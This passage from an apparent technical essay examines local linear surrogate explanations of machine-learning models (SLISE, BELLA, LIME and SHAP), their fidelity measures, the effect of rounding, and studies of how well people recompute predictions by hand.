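where $n$ is the number of cases. Every case within the tolerance lowers the sum by almost $\varepsilon^2$, and how closely it fits makes little further difference. No efficient exact method is known for this problem, so SLISE starts with a smoothed version that is easy to solve and sharpens it step by step.

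SLISE does force the equation through the explained case. It subtracts that case's feature values and prediction from those of every other case, and then fits an equation without an intercept. For the flat of 80 square metres at 2 km with a predicted rent of 1,110, the result has the form

$$\text{rent} = 1{,}110 + a\,(\text{area}-80) + b\,(\text{distance}-2)$$

The explained flat gets 1,110 whatever $a$ and $b$ are, so, as with any anchored equation, only other flats can test the coefficients.

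SLISE uses no distance measure, so the user does not have to define one, which is awkward when the features mix prices, ages and categories. But the cases an equation covers need not resemble the explained case. A house on the other side of the country belongs to the set if the equation gives a rent close to the model's prediction. SLISE lists the cases in the set, which tells the user where the equation holds in the existing data. For a new case, however, the user has to get the model's prediction and compare it with the equation's result to find out whether the case belongs, and by then has little need for the equation to estimate the prediction.

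Björklund and colleagues say that the tolerance should ideally be based on how much error is acceptable. In their experiments, they instead tried a range of values and chose the one whose equation covered closest to half of the data. A smaller tolerance gives a more local equation. For a classifier, they first convert the probabilities to log-odds. The tolerance is then also in log-odds, so it allows a larger error in probability near 0.5 than near 0 or 1.

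### BELLA: growing the neighbourhood

BELLA also uses real cases, and looks for the largest group around the explained case that one equation still describes well. It first measures how far every case in the table is from the explained one. For a numerical feature, the distance is the absolute difference between the standardised values. For a feature with two possible values, the distance is 0 if the cases match and 1 if they don't (the paper prints these two numbers the wrong way round). BELLA adds up these distances over all features.

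Categorical features with more than two values need a different measure, because gas heating, for example, is not obviously closer to district heating than to electric. BELLA compares two categories by how differently they occur with the values of other features. Suppose 90 percent of flats with district heating are in large blocks, compared with 40 percent of those with gas and 45 percent of those with electric heating. Based on building type, the distance between district heating and gas is 0.90 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.50, where 0.60 is the share of gas flats outside large blocks. The distance between electric heating and gas is only 0.05.

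None of these distances depends on the predictions, so a feature that is irrelevant to the model counts as much as a decisive one and can push otherwise similar cases out of the neighbourhood. MAPLE's forest largely avoids this problem.

BELLA next sorts the cases by distance and fits an equation to the nearest ones, starting with two cases per feature, or 22 customers for the 11 features of the telecom data. Radulovic and colleagues take this minimum from a statistical study, which found that two cases per feature keep the relative bias of the coefficients below 10 percent. BELLA then keeps enlarging the neighbourhood and refitting the equation until it has used the whole table. The algorithm as printed adds one case at a time, but the experiments used steps of 10 percent.

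To compare the neighbourhoods, BELLA gives each a score for the agreement between equation and predictions:

$$R = 1-\frac{\delta}{\mu}, \qquad \delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(\hat y_i-y_i)^2, \qquad \mu=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(\hat y_j-y_i)^2$$

In these formulas, $n$ is the number of cases in the neighbourhood, $y_i$ is the black-box prediction for case $i$ and $\hat y_i$ is the equation's value. So $\delta$ is the average squared gap between the equation's values and the predictions, and $\mu$ is what that average would be if somebody matched them at random. For example, if three flats have predicted rents of 900, 1,000 and 1,100 and the equation gives 930, 1,000 and 1,070, then $\delta$ is 600, $\mu$ is about 9,933 and $R$ is 0.94. An equation that gave 1,000 for all three flats would have an $R$ of 0.

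Maximising $R$ alone could lead to a tiny neighbourhood that an equation happens to fit well. BELLA therefore maximises the lower end of a confidence interval for $R$. It adds a margin of error of $t\,s/\sqrt{n}$ to $\delta$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the squared gaps and $t$ is close to 2 for all but the smallest samples. If $\delta$ is 600, $\mu$ is 10,000 and $s$ is 900, the lower bound is 0.90 with 25 cases and 0.93 with 400, although $R$ is 0.94 in both. BELLA computes the gaps on the same cases it used to fit the equation, so the bound is too optimistic for small neighbourhoods.

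A higher $R$ does not always mean a more accurate local equation, because $\mu$ grows as the neighbourhood takes in more varied cases. Radulovic and colleagues write that optimising $R$ amounts to optimising the equation's accuracy, which would be true if $\mu$ stayed the same. Suppose the equation is typically 20 dollars off for customers whose predicted values have a standard deviation of 25. For a least-squares fit, $R$ is then 0.53. In a wider neighbourhood, the equation is typically 40 dollars off, but the predictions have a standard deviation of 200, and $R$ is 0.98. BELLA would choose the wider neighbourhood, even though the error in dollars is twice as large. On the Wind dataset, it chose the entire training set for every case, so its local equation was a global one. Anyone who needs totals within a fixed number of dollars would have to add that limit to the search.

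### BELLA: selecting the features and refitting

For each neighbourhood it tries, BELLA fits the equation in three stages. It first removes features that the others nearly duplicate, because the Lasso selects unreliably among them. It keeps only features with a variance inflation factor below 10. This factor is $1/(1-R_j^2)$, where $R_j^2$ is the share of feature $j$'s variation that a linear regression on the other features accounts for, so the threshold corresponds to a share below 90 percent. If floor area and number of rooms are nearly interchangeable, both have a high factor, and the algorithm as printed would drop both. It would be better to remove one feature at a time and recalculate the factors after each removal.

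The Lasso then chooses among the remaining features. It minimises the squared gaps plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute coefficients, and a larger $\lambda$ makes more coefficients exactly zero. BELLA sets $\lambda$ by cross-validation. It divides the neighbourhood into five parts and predicts each part with an equation fitted to the other four. It then takes the $\lambda$ that leaves the fewest features among those whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. To avoid randomness, BELLA takes the five parts as consecutive rows of the data without shuffling them. The printed algorithm has already sorted the cases by distance, so the parts would be rings around the explained case, and one of them would hold the most distant fifth. This makes the test harder than it would be with shuffled parts, and a different order of rows could change which features are chosen.

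Finally, BELLA discards the Lasso's coefficients and fits an ordinary least-squares regression to the features the Lasso selected. This matters to anyone who does the sum, because the Lasso's penalty makes the coefficients too small. If the features are uncorrelated, it moves every standardised coefficient towards zero by the same amount. Suppose the true equation for rent is

$$\text{rent} = 900 + 150\,z_{\text{area}} - 60\,z_{\text{distance}} + 10\,z_{\text{storey}}$$

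and the Lasso moves each coefficient by 20. It leaves 130 for area, −40 for distance and nothing for the storey. For a flat on an average storey that is one standard deviation above average in area and one below in distance, the sum is then 900 + 130 + 40 = 1,070 instead of 1,110. A small, remote flat that should cost 690 comes to 730. The Lasso's totals are too close to the average at both ends, and a person who compared the two flats would find a difference of 340 instead of 420. After the refit the coefficients are 150 and −60 again, and both totals are right. The storey stays out, so flats on high floors still come out slightly too cheap.

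LIME's original procedure uses the same two steps, selecting and refitting. SLISE keeps the penalty in its final fit, but its equation has to pass through the explained case, so the shrinkage can change only the totals for other cases.

Unlike LIME and MAPLE, BELLA gives equal weight to every case in the neighbourhood, including the one being explained. Radulovic and colleagues acknowledge that giving the explained case extra weight would reduce the gap for that case, but they decided against it because they want an equation that holds for the whole neighbourhood with the same margin of error. This is a sensible choice for someone who wants to compare several similar cases, but a customer who only wants to recompute one prediction would be better off with the extra weight.

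### Real cases or synthetic ones

BELLA uses no random numbers, so it always returns the same equation for the same table and explained case. Someone else with the table can therefore check the fitting as well as the arithmetic. LIME draws its perturbed cases at random and MAPLE uses a random forest, so two runs can give a customer different explanations of the same prediction. A provider can prevent this by fixing the random seed, but a different seed would still give a different equation. SLISE can start its search from zero or from randomly chosen subsets, and its result depends on chance only with the random start.

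Radulovic and colleagues say that making BELLA deterministic adds computing time, because it has to search all the neighbourhoods without sampling. In their tests, BELLA's median time per explanation was 1.6 seconds, compared with 2.2 for LIME, but on a dataset with 81 features BELLA took 242 seconds and LIME took 22.

BELLA never queries the model and accepts any column of numbers, so the person fitting the equation has to check that the column holds the model's predictions. An equation fitted to observed rents instead may differ from the model wherever the model is wrong.

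Even with the right column, the equation can contain a feature that is only correlated with the one the model uses, such as the number of bathrooms in place of floor area. A single query that changed the number of bathrooms but not the floor area would expose this, because the prediction would stay the same. LIME makes thousands of such queries and varies the features independently. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* proves that a feature the model doesn't use gets a coefficient of zero, up to sampling noise, whereas BELLA doesn't guarantee this.

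Björklund and colleagues argue for using real cases instead. Two models can agree on every real case and differ only on combinations of values that never occur. LIME may then explain them differently, but the difference is of no use to someone who will only meet real cases. One of their examples is a classifier of particle jets, the sprays of particles that follow a collision. Randomly altered jets can violate the conservation of energy, and the classifier saw nothing like them in training, so its outputs for them are more or less arbitrary. They also point out that users can choose which question to ask by choosing which real cases to include. To find out why a model reads a handwritten digit as a 2 and not a 3, they gave SLISE only images of 2s and 3s.

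Real cases are better for comparing one existing customer with another, because features that are correlated in the data will also be correlated in the customers being compared. Synthetic cases are better for finding out whether the model responds to one particular feature. A person can combine the two by fitting the equation to real cases and then querying the model with one feature changed at a time, provided the changed cases are still plausible.

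Radulovic and colleagues' test on an ordinary linear regression is the only direct evidence on whether BELLA's equations reflect the model being explained. On average, the explanations included 85.12 percent of the regression's five most important features, or about 4.3 of the five. The regression's outputs lie exactly on a linear equation, so a fit that kept all the features would have recovered that equation perfectly. The omissions must therefore come from the steps that shorten BELLA's equation.

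The paper doesn't compare this figure with the rate expected by chance, which would be high on some datasets. When the black box was a neural network, BELLA's equations for the Electrical dataset had 9.4 of the 12 features on average. A random selection of that many features would include almost four of any given five. On the dataset with 81 features, the equations had about 14 terms, and a random selection of 14 features would include fewer than one of the five. The paper reports only the average over all the datasets, but a recovery rate of 85 percent would be impressive on the dataset with 81 features and only slightly better than chance on Electrical.

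## Doing the sum by hand: number of terms, rounding and how well people manage

A customer who receives a fitted equation can check it with their own feature values and the model's prediction. They write each value next to its coefficient, multiply the two, add the products to the intercept and subtract the prediction from the total. The result is the gap. Take the earlier rent equation, 550 + 7.5 × area − 20 × distance, and a flat of 80 square metres at 2 km. If the black-box model predicts 1,095, the worksheet looks like this:

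| | Value | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | | | 550 |
| Area (m²) | 80 | 7.5 | 600 |
| Distance (km) | 2 | −20 | −40 |
| Explained value | | | 1,110 |
| Prediction | | | 1,095 |
| Gap | | | 15 |

The sign of the gap matters when a person compares two cases. If one flat has a gap of 15 and a second has a gap of −15, the difference between them computed from the equation is off by 30.

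An equation with k terms besides the intercept takes k multiplications and k additions, so BELLA's four-term telecom equation takes eight operations. A customer who knows only the raw values also has to subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation for each feature, which brings the total to 16. For the dataset with 81 features, BELLA's equations have about 14 terms and take about 28 operations if the values are already standardised. On the same basis, a MAPLE equation with 54 terms takes 108. If the provider prints each term's contribution as well as its coefficient, a reader who gets a different total can find the line with the mistake.

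### How far rounding moves the total

Rounded coefficients are easier to multiply, but they change the total. Let $w_i$ be the exact coefficient of feature $i$ and $\tilde w_i$ the rounded one. Subtracting the exact equation from the rounded one leaves the sum of $(\tilde w_i - w_i)x_i$, so

$$|\text{rounding error}| \le \sum_i |\tilde w_i - w_i|\,|x_i|$$

plus whatever the provider rounded off the intercept. The actual error is often smaller than this bound, because some coefficients go up and others down.

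Suppose the provider rounds the area coefficient from 7.5 to 8. For the flat of 80 square metres, this raises the total by 0.5 × 80 = 40, from 1,110 to 1,150. If the formula instead uses differences from the average flat, 900 + 7.5 × (area − 60) − 20 × (distance − 5), the same rounding raises the total by only 10, to 1,120, because the reader multiplies the coefficient by 20 instead of 80.

The reader can get this benefit without the extra subtractions if the provider rounds the coefficients first and then calculates the raw intercept, as 900 − 8 × 60 + 20 × 5 = 520. The equation 520 + 8 × area − 20 × distance also gives 1,120. Neither form reduces the rounding error in the difference between two flats. If one is 50 square metres larger, rounding 7.5 to 8 changes the difference in rent by 25 in both forms.

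To decide how many digits to keep, the provider can divide the tolerable error by the number of terms, then divide each share by the largest number a reader might multiply that coefficient by. If the total may be off by 5 and there are two terms, each term may be off by 2.5. If areas lie within 40 square metres of the mean, the area coefficient may be off by 0.0625, so one decimal place is enough. If distances lie within 5 km of the mean, the distance coefficient may be off by 0.5, so a whole number is enough. With the old intercept and raw values of up to 100 square metres and 10 km, each coefficient would need one more digit.

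Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, built a display that shows how easily rounding can swamp a small gap. It explains a house price with four terms, mostly rounded to two significant figures, although the software calculates with the full numbers. One house has 1.75 bathrooms, 1,500 square feet, a grade of 6 and an age of 66 years. In thousands of dollars, the printed numbers give

$$396 - 2.2 \times 1.75 - 18 \times 1.5 - 7.1 \times 6 + 0.19 \times 66 = 335.1$$

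The display shows 336. The bound above allows for the difference, since rounding could shift the total by almost 2,000 dollars. But the display also reports that the surrogate is 0.077 percent below the black-box prediction, which is about 260 dollars. Nobody could confirm that from the printed numbers, though participants could see the precise ones by hovering over them. A provider who prints a rounded equation should also calculate the gap from that equation, since it is the one the reader has.

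Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, instead replaced each coefficient with a round number within a quarter of a standard error of it. The standard error estimates how much a coefficient would vary between samples of data, so the digits they dropped were mostly noise. This is a good reason not to print six decimal places, but the rule doesn't limit the error in the total.

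### Scoring systems

The simplest sums use only small whole numbers. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) describes risk scores as models that let people make quick predictions "by adding and subtracting a few small numbers". Doctors and courts use them widely. *FasterRisk* (2022) traces them back at least to Burgess, who gave prisoners between 0 and 21 points for their criminal history and demographics, and used the total to estimate how likely they were to succeed on parole.

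A risk score replaces the black-box model instead of explaining it. A person looks up the total score in a table to get the prediction, so there is no separate black-box prediction to compare it with. Radulovic and colleagues suggest investigating whether BELLA's equations could also replace black-box models.

Rounding an ordinary equation to whole numbers usually makes a poor risk score. Coefficients of 0.4, 0.3 and 1.2 become 0, 0 and 1, so two of the three features disappear. Multiplying everything by ten first gives 4, 3 and 12, which keeps the features but makes the sum harder. *FasterRisk* points out that it isn't obvious which multiplier is best. Ustun and Rudin instead search for the whole-number coefficients that fit the data best, using an algorithm that can certify that no better set exists, though this search is computationally hard in general.

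People get even these sums wrong in practice. Hospitals use early warning scores, in which a nurse converts each vital sign into points and adds them up. *‘Errors’ and omissions in paper-based early warning scores* cites a study, done during an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease, that found mistakes in more than 20 percent of totals, and adds that many sets of observations had no total. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, a systematic review, reports that staff miscalculated one such score for 18.9 percent of patients. In a simulation it covers, only 11 percent of trained nurses calculated a different score correctly. At the hospital described in *AutoPEWS*, the totals that nurses calculated for children often didn't match the vital signs on the same chart, which was a reason to automate the sum.

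Addition is probably not the main difficulty. *Critical Care Nurses Inadequately Assess SAPS II Scores of Very Ill Patients* found the most errors in heart rate and blood pressure, and suggests that one reason is that these have more point categories. Nurses' totals were too high for patients with low scores and too low for patients with high ones. With a linear equation in raw units, people don't have to look up categories for numerical features, so they avoid choosing the wrong one, but they have to multiply.

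### How accurately people calculate

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested how well people could do this calculation. Their motivating example was a defence lawyer who wants to verify a client's risk score. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who solved a simple addition and said they had really tried. Each person worked through a logistic regression, a decision tree and a small neural network, all trained on invented data with two to five features. For the regression, they filled in a worksheet much like the one above and then answered a yes-or-no question, which they would have got right half the time by guessing.

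| | Original case | One value changed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

For the changed case, participants saw their earlier calculations but had no blank worksheet to fill in.

The 64 percent for logistic regression is a weak result. If everyone who failed to complete the sum guessed yes or no, only about 27 percent completed it correctly. But the worksheet was harder than it needed to be. It had inputs such as −218 and coefficients such as −0.09, and in the last line participants had to calculate 1/(1 + 2.7^−total), with instructions for typing this into Google. They could have skipped that step, because the answer was yes whenever the total was zero or more. Slack and colleagues suspect that some participants didn't understand the task. People would probably do better with an equation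 for rent, which has no such last line, although a yes/no answer, unlike a predicted rent, can be right even if the total is wrong.

Participants took longer as the number of operations grew. Their accuracy clearly fell only for trees, but the regressions had at most five terms, so the experiment can't show what would happen with 14 terms. Slack and colleagues had planned to include data with ten features but dropped the idea after seeing how long people took in a pilot.

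Experts also struggle with logistic equations. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, surveyed AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan and analysed 36 responses. Participants saw the coefficients of two-feature models and judged how the output would change if one feature changed. Half of the models were logistic, and the others were linear approximations of them that gave probabilities directly. Participants judged the direction of the change well for both kinds, and slightly better for the linear ones. The share of correct answers about the size of the change was between 23 and 50 percentage points higher for the linear models. When participants judged size for the logistic models, "don't know" was the most common answer and correct answers were the least common.

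The participants didn't know what kind of model they were looking at and had no conversion table, so the study doesn't show that people would fail if they had a table. For readers without one, Dervovic and colleagues approximate the probability by dividing the log-odds by 5.2, adding 0.5 and cutting off the result at 0 and 1. For the earlier loan applicant with log-odds of 1.2, this gives 0.73 instead of 0.77. At log-odds of 2.7 it gives 1 instead of 0.94, so the approximation is unsuitable where the difference between likely and certain matters.

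People take shortcuts when they aren't being tested on arithmetic. In *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 24 students thought aloud as they used surrogate models with six features to predict an AI's classifications. Given a linear equation, some students multiplied and added, but skipped the small terms and estimated the rest. "The exact math involved is too complicated for me," one said about totals close to the cut-off. Others didn't multiply and went by the sign of each coefficient and whether the value looked high or low. In a larger study with 340 people, the approximate calculation did worse than this visual judgement when the values were large. This is another reason to write an equation as differences from the average, which keeps the numbers small.

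Printing signed contributions also helps. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) ran an experiment with 335 people, comparing contributions with plus and minus signs to importance scores without them. They inferred each person's strategy from the pattern of answers, excluding the 14 percent who seemed to answer at random. Everyone who saw signed contributions appeared to add them up, at least roughly. Of those who saw only importance scores, between 22 and 35 percent, depending on the dataset, appeared to ignore them. Rough addition is enough to decide between two classes, but not to detect a gap of 15 in a total of 1,110.

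The people in these experiments may also be better at this than the average customer. Bo and colleagues screened participants on whether they could interpret and use the coefficients, and 336 failed and 160 passed. The *CoAX* experiment excluded another 165 after a comprehension test. Some of those excluded were probably careless rather than incapable, but a provider can't assume that customers will be more careful.

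### Whether people do the sum, and whether it helps them judge the model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model. The model used two or eight features, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. They guessed the prediction most accurately when they could see two coefficients and least accurately when they could see eight, which was worse than when the coefficients were hidden.

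Anyone who added up the eight terms correctly would have matched the model, apart from rounding. So most participants with eight coefficients either didn't do the sum or got it wrong. They had little reason to bother, since each was paid a flat 2.50 dollars regardless of accuracy. Someone contesting a loan decision has more at stake, and so may be more willing to do the sum. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that, in earlier research on AI advice, people relied less on wrong advice when checking it was more worthwhile.

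Seeing the coefficients didn't make people better at judging the model either. The model added 350,000 dollars per bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see this coefficient gave estimates closer to the inflated prediction than participants who saw no coefficients, although seeing it should have made the error easier to spot. The result was the same in a second experiment with 750 people and prices a tenth as high.

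Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations. The extra numbers may have distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. People who could work out the model's prediction may also have anchored on it, because their guess at that prediction was still on the screen when they estimated the price. If the second explanation is right, recomputing a prediction correctly would itself draw people towards the model's mistake.

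Two further experiments suggest remedies. In one, 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and visible coefficients no longer did any harm. In the other, with 800 people, a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms improved people's estimates and essentially removed the disadvantage of visible coefficients. A person checking an equation can easily do both by writing down a rough estimate and looking for anything odd about the case before starting to multiply.

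There is also evidence that equations help. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the model's weakness by reading its coefficients, and so tested an apartment with three bathrooms. They were experts looking for a flaw, though, while their participants were pricing apartments. In a pilot, people who had seen the two-feature model also guessed its predictions for new apartments more accurately, presumably because they remembered the price per bathroom and per square foot.

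*Evaluating Explainable AI* reports a similar benefit from LIME. In 39 tests, trained undergraduates predicted a model's classifications before and after seeing explanations. When the model predicted income from a table of personal data, LIME raised their accuracy by about 11 percentage points (with a margin of error of 9 points), from an average of around 71 percent before any explanations. LIME made no clear difference for film reviews, and none of the other four methods clearly helped with either kind of data. LIME's explanations already included the sum of the weights, so the students could have benefited from the equation without doing any arithmetic. The students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict whether they answered correctly, so asking customers whether they find an equation helpful is a poor way to learn whether it helps them.

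The benefit of a local equation may not last beyond the case it explains. Bo and colleagues compared a single equation for all houses with separate local equations. With the explanation in view, people with local equations estimated the black-box prediction much more accurately than people with the single equation. Without the explanation, they did worse on large houses than people who had learned two fixed equations, one for ordinary houses and one for large ones. A customer with an equation for one flat should therefore keep it to hand when viewing the next, and check that it still applies.

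*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports a large experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. When a wrong explanation contained inconsistencies, people relied on it less. A sum might therefore help people notice a faulty explanation, because a total that doesn't match its terms is such an inconsistency, but they have to do the sum to discover it.

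These experiments don't show whether doing the sum improves judgement. Slack's participants had to calculate but never judged whether the model was right, while Poursabzi-Sangdeh's judged the model without having to calculate. A direct test would give everyone the same surrogate equation, require only half of them to complete the worksheet, and compare how many in each group noticed a bad prediction.

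## Measuring the gap between the recomputed value and the prediction

When a person has added up the terms correctly, any difference left between the total and the prediction is the surrogate's own error. At the explained case x, this is the gap, g(x) − f(x). The earlier rent equation gives 1,110 for a flat with a predicted rent of 1,095, so its gap is 15. To find out how well the equation does on similar flats, somebody has to choose test cases $z_1, \dots, z_n$, get the model's prediction for each and average the squared errors:

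$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\big(g(z_i)-f(z_i)\big)^2, \qquad R^2=1-\frac{D}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\big(f(z_i)-\bar f\big)^2}$$

D is the mean squared difference between the recomputed value and the prediction, and its square root is a typical error in the units of the prediction. Local R-squared is 1 minus the ratio of D to the variance of the predictions. Suppose four similar flats have predicted rents of 1,000, 1,050, 1,150 and 1,200, and the equation is off by 10, −20, 20 and −10. D is then 250, the typical error is about 16, and R-squared is 0.96.

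A tenant can use the gap to see how far off the equation is for their own flat, and the typical error to see how far off it usually is for similar flats. R-squared compares the equation with a simpler rule that gives every similar flat the average predicted rent. If the four predicted rents were 1,080, 1,090, 1,110 and 1,120 and the errors stayed the same, the typical error would still be 16, but R-squared would be zero. Like BELLA's score $R$, R-squared rises when the cases are more varied, even if the errors in money stay the same.

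*Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019) uses "point-fidelity" for the squared error at the explained case and "neighbourhood-fidelity" for the average of that error over a neighbourhood. Other papers use "faithfulness" for a different kind of measure. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) scored three explanation methods on 32 datasets by changing features and checking whether the prediction moved as the methods' importance scores implied. That score does not compare a value recomputed from an equation with the prediction. One of the methods, which works by removing features, often scored 0.98 or more, and Pereira and colleagues suspect this is because the method and the test work in much the same way.

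The measured gap also depends on the choice of test cases. LIME's fitting routine returns the surrogate's value at the explained case and an R-squared, but it computes the R-squared on the same perturbed cases it used to fit the surrogate. *ABLE* (2025) keeps separate points for testing, and *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) draws 50,000 synthetic cases within a stated radius.

### Why a matching sum is free

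Anyone can write an equation with a gap of zero by choosing any slopes $b$ and using the same form as SLISE:

$$g(x') = f(x) + b\cdot(x'-x)$$

The second term is zero when the case $x'$ is the explained case $x$. For the flat of 80 square metres at 2 km, one such equation is

$$\text{rent} = 1{,}655 - 7.5 \times \text{area} + 20 \times \text{distance}$$

The sum is 1,655 − 600 + 40 = 1,095, which matches the prediction. But in this equation, larger flats are cheaper and rents rise with distance from the centre. The sensible equation does worse on this test because its gap is 15.

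A provider can also remove the gap by changing only the intercept of an existing equation. In BELLA's telecom example, the total was 557.68 dollars and the prediction was 551. Lowering the intercept by 6.68, to 451.79, makes the sum 551 and leaves all four coefficients unchanged. If the text-message coefficient had the wrong sign before, it still does, so a matching sum is not evidence that the coefficients are correct.

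The shift also lowers the totals for the other 476 customers by 6.68 dollars, but this increases the typical error only slightly. The errors of a least-squares equation average zero over the cases used to fit it, so the shift adds exactly 6.68², or about 45, to the mean squared disagreement. If the typical error was 24 dollars, it becomes 24.9.

The gap is more informative when it hasn't been forced to zero, because it is then one sample of the equation's error. In *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, White and d'Avila Garcez (2019) tested LIME on a random forest that classifies irises. In about 20 percent of the explanations, the value from LIME's equation differed from the forest's probability by more than 0.4. On credit data, LIME's equations had an average adjusted R-squared of about 0.7 and put over 94 percent of the test cases in the right class, but they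 were off by 0.08 at the explained case. Their own method, CLEAR, forces its regression through the explained case, so its gap can't reveal such errors.

The main accuracy comparison in the BELLA paper seems to measure only the gap. Radulovic and colleagues report an error of zero for SHAP on all 12 datasets and remark that giving the explained case more weight would improve BELLA's result. Both the zero error and the remark make sense if they measured the errors at the explained cases. On the telecom data, the root-mean-square errors were 4 dollars for MAPLE, 24 for BELLA and 172 for LIME. These figures are informative because none of the three methods forces its equation through the explained case, but a provider could reduce all of them to zero by shifting each equation's intercept.

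Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, give an example in which SHAP has the smaller gap but LIME has the smaller neighbourhood error. A random forest put a person's probability of being a frequent caffeine user at 0.72. They turned SHAP's contributions into a linear equation and kept only the four largest terms, which gave 0.67. LIME's four-term equations were off by 0.22 on average. Over a neighbourhood of synthetic cases, however, LIME scored 0.762 for agreement with the forest and SHAP only 0.375. Amparore and colleagues point out that this score favours LIME, which fits its equations to cases drawn in the same way. Even so, SHAP's near-perfect sum for this person was little guide to how well its equation matched the forest for similar people.

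*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) proves that SHAP contributions can add up exactly while crediting features that the model does not use for that prediction. Its example is a model that switches between two equations. Suppose the predicted rent depends on floor area in the city centre and on garden size elsewhere, at 10 per square metre of garden. Half of all flats are central, and the features are independent. A central flat with a garden 40 square metres larger than average then gets a SHAP contribution of 100 for its garden, although its predicted rent does not depend on garden size. This happens because SHAP averages over all orders of revealing the features, and half of those orders reveal the garden before the location.

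### A good average can hide errors near the explained case

An average over the neighbourhood is a better test than the gap, but it depends on where the test cases lie. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, examined this with a neural network trained to separate two interlocking half-moons of points. Burger picked 50 cases where the network was undecided, with a probability between 0.49 and 0.51, and explained each with a logistic surrogate, a linear equation for the log-odds. Burger fitted each surrogate to 3,000 random points scattered around the explained case with a standard deviation of 1, then tested it on another 4,500 points drawn in the same way.

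Burger also wanted to know whether a surrogate did better than a simple alternative, and defined Target-Model Skill as

$$\text{TMS} = 1-\frac{D(g,f)}{D(r,f)}$$

Here $r$ is a reference predictor. In this experiment, it always predicted the network's average probability over the points used for fitting. A score of 1 means the surrogate matches the network exactly, 0 means it is no better than $r$, and a negative score means it is worse.

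| Distance from the explained case | Share of test points | Mean squared disagreement | Target-Model Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| All | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

The squared disagreement near the explained case was about twice the overall figure, which corresponds to a typical error in probability of 0.33 nearby and 0.23 overall. The overall figure averages the three regions, weighted by their share of test points, and so few points lay near the explained case that the large errors there hardly affected it. At the explained case itself, the average gap was 0.19, so a predicted probability of 0.50 might be recomputed as about 0.31 or 0.69.

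Target-Model Skill equals R-squared when the reference is the average prediction over the test cases. Burger used the average of the whole neighbourhood as the reference for every region. Within the inner region, that region's own average would have fit the predictions at least as well, so R-squared there would be at most 0.258, and probably lower.

Burger chose 50 difficult cases, all lying where the network switches from one class to the other. The neighbourhood was also very wide, since each half-moon has a radius of 1 and points scattered with a standard deviation of 1 cover much of the dataset. A narrower neighbourhood would probably have given a better fit near the explained case, but LIME's default is also wide. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) had already found on half-moons that LIME's surrogates follow the overall shape of the data and agree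 less well with the model close to the explained case.

Koriche and colleagues split the error differently. Their relevance error averages over only the cases to which the equation gives the same total as the explained case. They show that it can be tiny while the error over all cases is large, because it doesn't limit the errors for cases with other totals. A tenant comparing a cheap flat with an expensive one needs the equation to be accurate for those other cases too.

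### Test cases that cannot exist

Even well-placed test cases are of little use if they are impossible. Burger's second experiment used five numerical features from the Adult dataset of US census records: age, years of education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. For each of 250 people, Burger generated 5,000 similar cases by adding Gaussian noise to the features. About 73 percent of these cases broke a physical constraint, usually because a capital gain or loss was negative.

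For a person with no capital gains or losses, random noise makes each of these two values negative half the time. At least one is therefore negative in three out of four cases.

Burger also tried noise that preserved the correlations between features, which reduced unusual combinations of values. In breast-cancer data, where a tumour's mean radius and mean perimeter have a correlation of about 0.998, independent noise produced unusual pairs 66 percent of the time and correlated noise 12 percent. But correlated noise can push values below zero just as easily, so the share of impossible people in the census data stayed at 73 percent. Drawing real records from each person's 150 nearest neighbours produced no violations.

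The 73 percent figure depends on which features are used. When Burger ran LIME's own sampler on six Adult features, leaving out capital gains and losses, only 0.2 percent of the cases broke a physical constraint. The only numerical features in that set were age and working hours, which are well above zero for most people. A provider with features that are zero for many customers, such as debts, savings or number of late payments, should expect a result closer to 73 percent.

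Impossible test cases make the neighbourhood error hard to interpret, because it partly measures how well the equation and the black box agree on customers who will never apply. As Burger points out, such cases don't prove that the equation is wrong for possible ones.

### Different coefficients with the same error

Even when the test cases are realistic, a small error does not prove that the coefficients are right. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a study of energy systems, nevertheless concludes from a high local R-squared that LIME's coefficients represent the model's local behaviour well. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) likewise treats high agreement as a sign of a trustworthy explanation.

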